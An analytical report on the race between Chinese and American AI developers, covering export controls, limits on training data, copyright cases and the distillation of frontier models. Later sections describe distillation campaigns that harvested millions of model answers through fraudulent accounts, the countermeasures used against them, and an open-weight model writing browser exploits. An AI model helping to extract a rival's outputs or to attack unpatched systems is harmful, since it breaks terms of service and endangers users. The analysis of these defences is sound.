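Chinese developers can train models on domestic chips, but most have reasons to avoid it. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, while Nvidia's is mature. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global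 Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to support training.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But a year later a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Liang is more credible on this point because Huawei sells a domestic alternative to the banned chips.

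The controls seem to have reduced the amount of computing power in China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, compared with 72% in the United States. Smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. That puts the total at around 2 million, only slightly more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had.

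*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in a year, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the shipment would also more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

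The evidence that the controls have held back Chinese models is weaker. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which come mainly from Chinese developers, were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Such a small gap is hard to explain if a country's computing power determines how good its models are. Chinese developers could partly get around the shortage by renting chips abroad, and could learn from models that American companies had already paid to develop.

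The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, which is consistent with the controls starting to work, but such a small change could have many causes. The shortage may affect customers more than models. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, although low prices could also explain that. Past results may understate the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies still had stockpiled memory and could rent chips abroad. By the end of 2027 Huawei will probably have spent a full year without its stockpile, and the rule on overseas data centres will have been in force for most of that time.

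## How far a shortage of clean data limits training

Chip factories can expand, but nobody can quickly produce much more human writing. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Will we run out of data?* that ten million people typing eight hours a day would add about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Developers may run short of clean data because there is too little text for ever larger training runs, because AI output spoils some of it, or because copyright law keeps them from using much of it. On current trends, sometime between 2027 and 2029 the largest runs will need about as much text as the public web can supply. That probably won't stop training, because developers can reuse text and generate more. But the best evidence that these substitutes work comes from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the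 answers.

### How much human text exists

Villalobos and colleagues revised their study in 2024. They started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly

$$\frac{250\times10^{9} \times 7000}{4} \approx 4.4\times10^{14}$$

tokens, or 440 trillion. When they simulated the full range of each input, the median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

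Two adjustments turn this into an effective stock. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but training on it several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. With middle values of 20% and fourfold, the adjustments nearly cancel out and leave about 400 trillion tokens. Summaries of the study also give about 300 trillion.

The largest training sets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4× a year, while the stock of text was growing by at most 10%. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on training compute. Their median estimate was that developers would use the full stock by 2028, and Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The original version of the study had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). The date moved partly because developers had learned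 to train on the same text more than once, and because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and other selected sources.

Newer estimates of training compute allow a rough update. If a developer uses τ tokens for each parameter, a run with compute *C* needs

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\tau C}{6}}$$

tokens. The most efficient ratio for training alone is about 20, but developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time. The table applies three ratios to GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then assumes that training compute keeps growing 5× a year.

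| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size | When the largest run would need 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56 trillion | early 2029 |
| 100 | 125 trillion | early 2028 |
| 400 | 250 trillion | spring 2027 |

These dates are probably too early, because they are based on the assumption that all compute goes into pretraining on text, but a growing share goes to reinforcement learning. A developer that reaches the limit can also train a larger model on the same text, although it will gain less from the extra compute.

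Some kinds of text are already scarce. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists high-quality code, mathematics and medical text as scarce.

### What repeated text is worth

The standard experiments on repeating training data come from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

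From these runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the amount of unique text, and *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant *R*\* is about 15 and sets how quickly repetition loses its value. For four passes, *R* is 3 and

$$D' = U\left[1 + 15\left(1 - e^{-3/15}\right)\right] \approx 3.7\,U$$

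| Passes | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0× |
| 4 | 3.7× |
| 16 | 10.5× |
| 40 | 14.9× |
| No limit | 16× |

Forty passes take ten times as much compute as four but are worth only four times as much text.

Newer results suggest that repeated data loses value sooner than the older formula predicts. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes when models saw up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The older formula predicts about 25 passes. In about a quarter of the runs where the comparison was possible, repetition left a model worse than a single pass would have, which cannot happen under the older formula.

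The newer results still support the stock estimate's allowance for repetition. If each repeat is worth half as much as the first pass, five passes make text worth three times as much as a single pass, and ten make it worth 5.5 times as much. But Chai and Xiong's models were very small. When they kept the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion.

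Developers with plenty of compute can get more from the same text by changing how they train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens. Larger models and more passes over the text soon led to overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. They prevented this by increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, up to 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, even with unlimited compute, the ordinary method would need 5.2 times as much text to match the best result from these changes.

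If that gain held at the frontier, it would delay the shortage by about two years, since the need for text grows about 2.2× a year when compute grows 5× a year. Kim and colleagues' scaling laws predict that the gain persists with more text, but a frontier model trains on several hundred thousand times as much text as their models did. The method also needs far more compute for each token of text, so using it to ease the data shortage would increase the need for chips.

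### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each one learns from text the previous one generated. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) explains that rare cases disappear and the output drifts towards a bland average.

A simple example shows why. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by its predecessor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

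$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the disease is missing from one model's training data, that model cannot write about it, so no later model will learn about it either. Even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the chance that the disease has disappeared from the data rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not normally throw away their human text. They compared two ways of using AI output in a simple linear model. If each generation's output replaces all earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of error, and after *n* generations the total is *n* times the original. If developers keep everything, the *n*th generation's output is only 1/*n* of the data, and it adds only 1/*n*² as much error. The total then stays below a fixed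 limit:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, but it defines collapse differently. It finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of human and AI text unless the AI share shrinks towards zero, and that the effect can be worse in larger models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit as collapse, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on the mixture with training on the same amount of human data. An error that levels off at 1.64 times the original is therefore collapse only under the second definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have used eight definitions.

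AI text on the web mostly adds to human text instead of replacing it, so the web does not meet the conditions for errors to keep growing, which would be the most serious result for a developer. A smaller loss of quality is more likely, especially on rare subjects.

### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrects for mistakes made by AI-text detectors. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

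Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much lower share, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They counted only pages that a single detector flagged as showing significant signs of AI authorship, and did not correct for AI text that it missed. Different methods probably explain much of the gap, but such a large uncertainty also shows that developers would find it hard to filter out AI text reliably.

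Both studies found less AI text on the sites that developers are likely to value most. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and large institutions, and on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites. In the English-language study, about 1% of pages on US government and university domains showed signs of AI text.

If removing every affected page eliminated 24% of the effective stock, the largest run would reach the limit only about four months earlier. New text is a bigger problem, because more than a third of the English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. People may also be writing less in public. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, monthly questions fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Huxiu's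 *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026).

Text from before 2023 is valuable because people wrote almost all of it. A developer that saved the web early has only a limited advantage over one that starts collecting now, because Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes its old copies of the web. Visokay and colleagues used copies going back to 2019. Private archives and books give a more lasting advantage because rivals cannot easily download them. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months.

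### What developers may lawfully use

Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away, or they can block them. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, partly for allegedly getting around such technical barriers, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.

Most of the US litigation concerns fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier uses the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original. In 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training a language model is a highly "transformative" use, which counts in a developer's favour. But under the ruling against Anthropic, a developer can still be liable for pirating books, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. Meta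 won the other case because the authors suing it had no evidence that its models reduced book sales or licensing income.

The judges disagreed about market harm. PYMNTS reported that William Alsup dismissed the concern by comparing AI training to "training schoolchildren to write well", while Vince Chhabria warned that training would not be fair use "in many circumstances". Authors with better evidence could therefore win the next case.

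Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in US history, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’*. That is about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025, but more than ten times what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. If payments this large become normal, they will be much harder for small developers to afford than for large ones.

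In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled for the first time on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The start-up Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of legal points) to frame the memos' questions. The court held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use.

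Mills interprets the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) also expects it to affect generative AI. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The decision may have a narrower reach than Mills suggests. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), the judge who wrote the opinion, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to replace Westlaw directly, and its search engine only returned passages from court opinions and wrote no text of its own.

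A case closer to frontier training was still undecided in early November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of infringing copyright in 10.8 million works. US law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work that qualifies. If all 10.8 million qualified, OpenAI would owe at least $8.1 billion, about four fifths of its revenue for the third quarter.

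The US government supports OpenAI's fair-use defence, and the law professor Sag (2026) argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing text on the scale of the internet is impossible. The Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

A broad defeat would make the legal shortage much worse than the physical one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a collection of 2 trillion tokens that contains no proprietary text. Training on it four times would be about as useful as training once on 7.4 trillion different tokens, enough for an efficient training run of about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close to GPT-4's compute and less than 2% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Even less text is available for a single language. *The German Commons*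 (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text.

### Text that models write

Synthetic text is far cheaper than new human writing. Generating 100 trillion tokens with GLM-5.2 would cost $410 million at its June 2026 price of $4.10 per million tokens. The ten million typists would write slightly fewer tokens in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Generating a token also takes about a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it, so using a model to generate all the text for a successor of its own size adds about a third to the compute for training. If the generating model has ten times as many parameters as the successor, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training, so a developer would be more likely to use a large model for a small part of the text.

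A model cannot supply facts it never learned, but it can rewrite existing text in new ways. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites earlier work that used rephrased web pages as an alternative to repeating data. Kim and colleagues found that a model distilled from another of the same size had a lower loss than its teacher. When they distilled a group of eight models into one, the new model kept 83% of the improvement from averaging the eight.

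The largest saving was in mathematics, where a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text outperformed a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion. This result came from better use of human text, so a developer should probably try repetition and stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting) before paying for large amounts of synthetic text.

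### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning avoids some of the problems of synthetic text because a program can reject wrong answers, so the training data can contain solutions that no person has written. Villalobos and colleagues pointed to AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

Reasoning models show how much this could reduce the need for text. Epoch AI estimated a tenfold cut in pretraining compute, which means about a threefold cut in text if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. That would be a one-off delay of almost a year and a half in reaching a shortage of text.

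However, the learning signal is expensive. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while a pass-or-fail check gives one result for an entire attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. Each operation also costs about twice as much as in pretraining, judging by the midpoints of Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges.

Developers also need enough tasks whose results a program can check. A program can test whether code runs or an equation balances, but it cannot easily tell whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is sound. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether the success of synthetic data in mathematics and games would extend to fields where results are harder to check. A shortage of human text is therefore likely to affect models' general knowledge and judgement more than their programming ability.

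### Users' conversations

Developers with many customers have a growing supply of text that others cannot collect. By October 2026, OpenRouter alone took less than three weeks to handle as much text as the effective stock of public text. But some of this is AI output or material that agents reread, so the useful part is much smaller. That part includes people's questions and corrections, and signs of whether an answer worked.

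Private messages and social media posts are another possible source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about one quadrillion tokens. Using all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. No developer could easily get all of it, because rival companies each control part of it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has more than most.

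## How well and how cheaply frontier models can be copied

A developer that lacks the leaders' customers and computing power can still learn from their models. The best open-weight models are now roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic and three US agencies say that Chinese developers trained several of these open-weight models partly on answers collected from American models. Collecting those answers costs little compared with developing a frontier model. It is much less clear how much of the followers' progress the answers explain, because followers can also catch up in several other ways.

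### How distillation works

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traced distillation to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The idea was to pass the abilities of a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" that would be cheaper to run. In the traditional form, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a language model that predicts the next word *v* after a text *x*, training adjusts the student to minimise

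$$-\sum_v p_T(v\mid x)\,\log p_S(v\mid x)$$

where *p* with the subscript *T* is the teacher's probability and *p* with the subscript *S* is the student's. If the teacher gives "doctor" 70%, "physician" 25% and "nurse" 5%, a single example teaches the student all three numbers.

Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it outputs. The training text for a student model then has "doctor" in most examples, "physician" in some and "nurse" in a few. Over many examples the student learns the same probabilities, but it needs far more data than if it were trained on the probabilities directly.

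With today's language models, distillation usually goes as follows:

1. The developer starts with a pretrained base model, either its own or an open-weight one.
2. It writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
3. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
4. It throws out answers that are wrong or poorly written.
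5. It fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.
6. It may then have the teacher grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

The fourth step can make the training data more accurate than the teacher usually is. If a teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem in a set and makes four independent attempts at each, it will solve about 97% of them at least once (1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97). A program that can recognise correct solutions then selects a right answer to nearly every problem for the student to learn from.

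The first step is why distillation cannot copy a whole model. As Toner told the senators, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, but the developer still has to do the rest.

Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026). The current dispute is about companies that use fraudulent accounts to collect huge numbers of answers from a competitor's models, in violation of its terms of service.

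### Other ways to catch up

Followers can learn a great deal from published research. Meta and DeepSeek described their methods in enough detail for Barnett to list 36 pretraining improvements in two of their models. An open-weight model saves even more work, because a follower can build on it without paying for pretraining. Matsuoka's estimate that an imitator could match the previous frontier for $40 million depends on building on an open-weight model.

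Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. Toner noted that they often carry training secrets in their heads, and that an important secret may fit in a sentence or two. Some followers may also benefit from theft. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Stolen weights would be worth more, because the thief would have the finished model.

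A follower also gains from knowing that something can be done. OpenAI showed with its first reasoning models that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek still had to work out how to build one, but it could skip some of the exploration that takes up most of a leader's R&D compute.

Followers can also use the leaders' models for engineering and research. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese technology company Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and to research new model designs. This benefit would remain even if distillation (training on a leading model's answers) stopped working.

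### Alpaca and the copying of style

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford made a well-known early attempt at cheap copying (*Alpaca*, 2023). They started with the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters. They then gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model 175 human-written instructions and answers and had it produce 52,000 similar ones for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

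Five of the researchers then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. With a sample of that size, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere between 43% and 58%, so the models could have been equally good or noticeably different. The instructions were also for everyday tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made up facts more often than OpenAI's model did. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been true since 1974.

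Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much ability such copies gain. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations already posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the best copy with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and judged the copy's answer equal or better about 70% of the time.

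On tests with known answers, however, the copies did no better than their base models on academic knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. One copy answered a technical question in the same format as ChatGPT, with a neat introduction, list and summary, but nearly everything in the answer was wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

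This finding weakens the evidence in Sernau's "no moat" memo, which relied on people's preference for a copy called Koala. One of Koala's developers later co-wrote "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs."

Copying a narrow skill worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 generated questions and answers resembling one factual test, it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. They concluded that imitation could transfer a particular skill, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and far more varied collection of its answers. Their largest collection had 150 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what a model sees in pretraining.

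### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models removed some of the obstacles to copying. They work through intermediate steps, try alternatives and correct mistakes, whereas an ordinary model's answer to a mathematics problem may show little more than the result. A student model trained on this reasoning can learn a method that applies to other problems. Developers can also check answers in mathematics and programming, which lets them remove the kind of confident errors that Alpaca and its successors copied.

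A follower can also now start from a strong open-weight model that already has much of the knowledge the 2023 copies lacked, so fine-tuning has less to add. This fits the finding that a better base model mattered more than fine-tuning on more conversations.

Anthropic says its own experiments show that a student model distilled from a frontier model can become more capable in biology or cybersecurity even when the training answers contain little about either subject. This appears to contradict the 2023 result, but that result concerned specific facts, such as those about Tanzania, which help with a much narrower range of questions than general reasoning can. Anthropic published no test scores with the claim, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is.

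### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

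OpenAI and Google made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' answers, Just Security reported.

By September, Anthropic had identified new campaigns by seven Chinese companies and published totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
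| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures count requests, not training examples. For example, Z.ai used most of its requests over one ten-day period to tidy up answers it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

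The US government supported the accusations the same month. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

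Some details in the advisory do not fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after both DeepSeek models came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July 2026. But Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Z.ai.

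### Replies from China and the accusers' interests

In June, the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked Alibaba about an earlier version of the accusation but had not received a response when it published its article. The article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian is also connected to the dispute, because Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from resellers.

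Anthropic loses revenue if customers switch to cheaper models trained on its answers. It also campaigns for tighter limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that China's rapid progress, which could suggest that those limits do not work, depends in significant part on American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter controls again in July and gave distillation as a reason. The US agencies want to preserve an American lead.

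The accusations may still be true. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular companies with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms, and several American developers report the same behaviour. But the totals are one company's figures. SCSP, a US think tank, shares Anthropic's concern, yet its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* calls such totals allegations that nobody has independently verified.

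### What it costs to collect and use the answers

Distillation is attractive partly because it can cost relatively little. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. That output would cost roughly $7.5 million at Claude Opus 4.8's June 2026 price of $25 per million output tokens. Long prompts could make the total cost several times higher. But the actual amount of text may be much smaller, since the US agencies refer only to billions of tokens.

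Paying people $10 each to write 151 million worked solutions would cost $1.5 billion. Distillation therefore saves most on expert labour.

Training on the answers is cheaper than buying them. At 300 billion tokens, the answers would equal 2% of the text DeepSeek used for V3. Training a model like V3 on them once would take about 57,000 chip-hours, or roughly $110,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for export controls, that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. Fine-tuning a student model on a rival's answers does not need many chips, although pretraining it and improving it with reinforcement learning do.

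On these assumptions, the Alibaba collection would also be 2,000 times as large as the biggest one tested in 2023. Followers can now gather the enormous data set that broad imitation then seemed to require.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the Chinese companies' work. Such campaigns show how much the companies wanted the data, but the data may have improved their models only a little. Measuring the effect would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the harvested answers and one without. None of the accusers has published such a comparison for a Chinese model.

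Several researchers think Washington overestimates the importance of distillation. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, found strong evidence that Chinese companies use it but considered other factors at least as important. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributed R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, and credited Moonshot with developing its own method for coordinating groups of agents. Fedasiuk expected that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

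Sokhansanj pointed to DeepSeek, which had some of China's best models but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. That argument is weaker now, because DeepSeek had 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February, and it could have been collecting answers from other American models all along. However, the July exchanges cannot explain how good DeepSeek's models were before then.

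Distillation also poorly explains the timing of Chinese progress. SCSP compared the best American and Chinese scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to about 9 that November. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or within a few months of late 2024, the earliest date the US agencies give for the campaigns. Smaller or undetected harvesting may have helped earlier, and SCSP warns that the index can't be used to separate the effects of copying from those of Chinese engineering.

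Distillation probably helps most in post-training, where good examples of reasoning and programming are expensive to produce. It is a less convincing explanation for the quality of the base models, which are pretrained on trillions of tokens.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The lag between open-weight and closed models is the number of months since the best closed models reached the scores that the best open-weight model has now. Estimates of the lag vary with the subject and the date.

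| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, AISI | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber capabilities, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute. The October estimate, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It does not show that the lag has grown since July, because the two organisations used different tests and their ranges overlap.

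More recent scores also suggest a lag of about four months in general capabilities. SCSP gives 163 points for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. The best scores on the index have been rising by 14 points a year, so the five-point gap is a little over four months of progress.

Cybersecurity is a useful case because Anthropic says Z.ai deliberately targeted it. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai allegedly collected answers to security problems from another American developer's models and used Claude to grade them. If so, GLM-5.3 was still at least half a year behind despite focused distillation. Nobody knows how far behind it would have been without it.

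These lags are between models on the market. A leader can protect its most capable model by not selling it to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use. But a developer that withholds its best model gives up much of the revenue that would pay for the next one.

### Whether equal scores mean equal work

Open-weight models can do valuable real-world work despite the lag. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model worked out how to attack browsers that still lacked the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

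A distilled model should also do well at this kind of work, since an attack either succeeds or fails and the model can keep trying. Tasks that are harder to check are a harder test. The raters in 2023 mistook ChatGPT's style for its knowledge, and customers could make the same mistake with a business plan or a legal memo today. Fogelson and colleagues also showed that models with similar scores on short questions can differ greatly on long projects.

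Programmers on OpenRouter still pay a premium for leading closed models, which suggests that they notice a difference. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly gave some customers Claude's answers in secret. If they did, they may have considered those answers better than their own models', although they may mainly have wanted the data. Either way, some of the praise for Kimi and DeepSeek could belong to Claude. The effect was probably small. In the one episode for which Anthropic gives a figure, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests over ten days.

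### Technical defences and what they cost customers

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the reasoning tokens distillers extracted. Anthropic's measures include showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original and blocking requests that look like extraction attempts.

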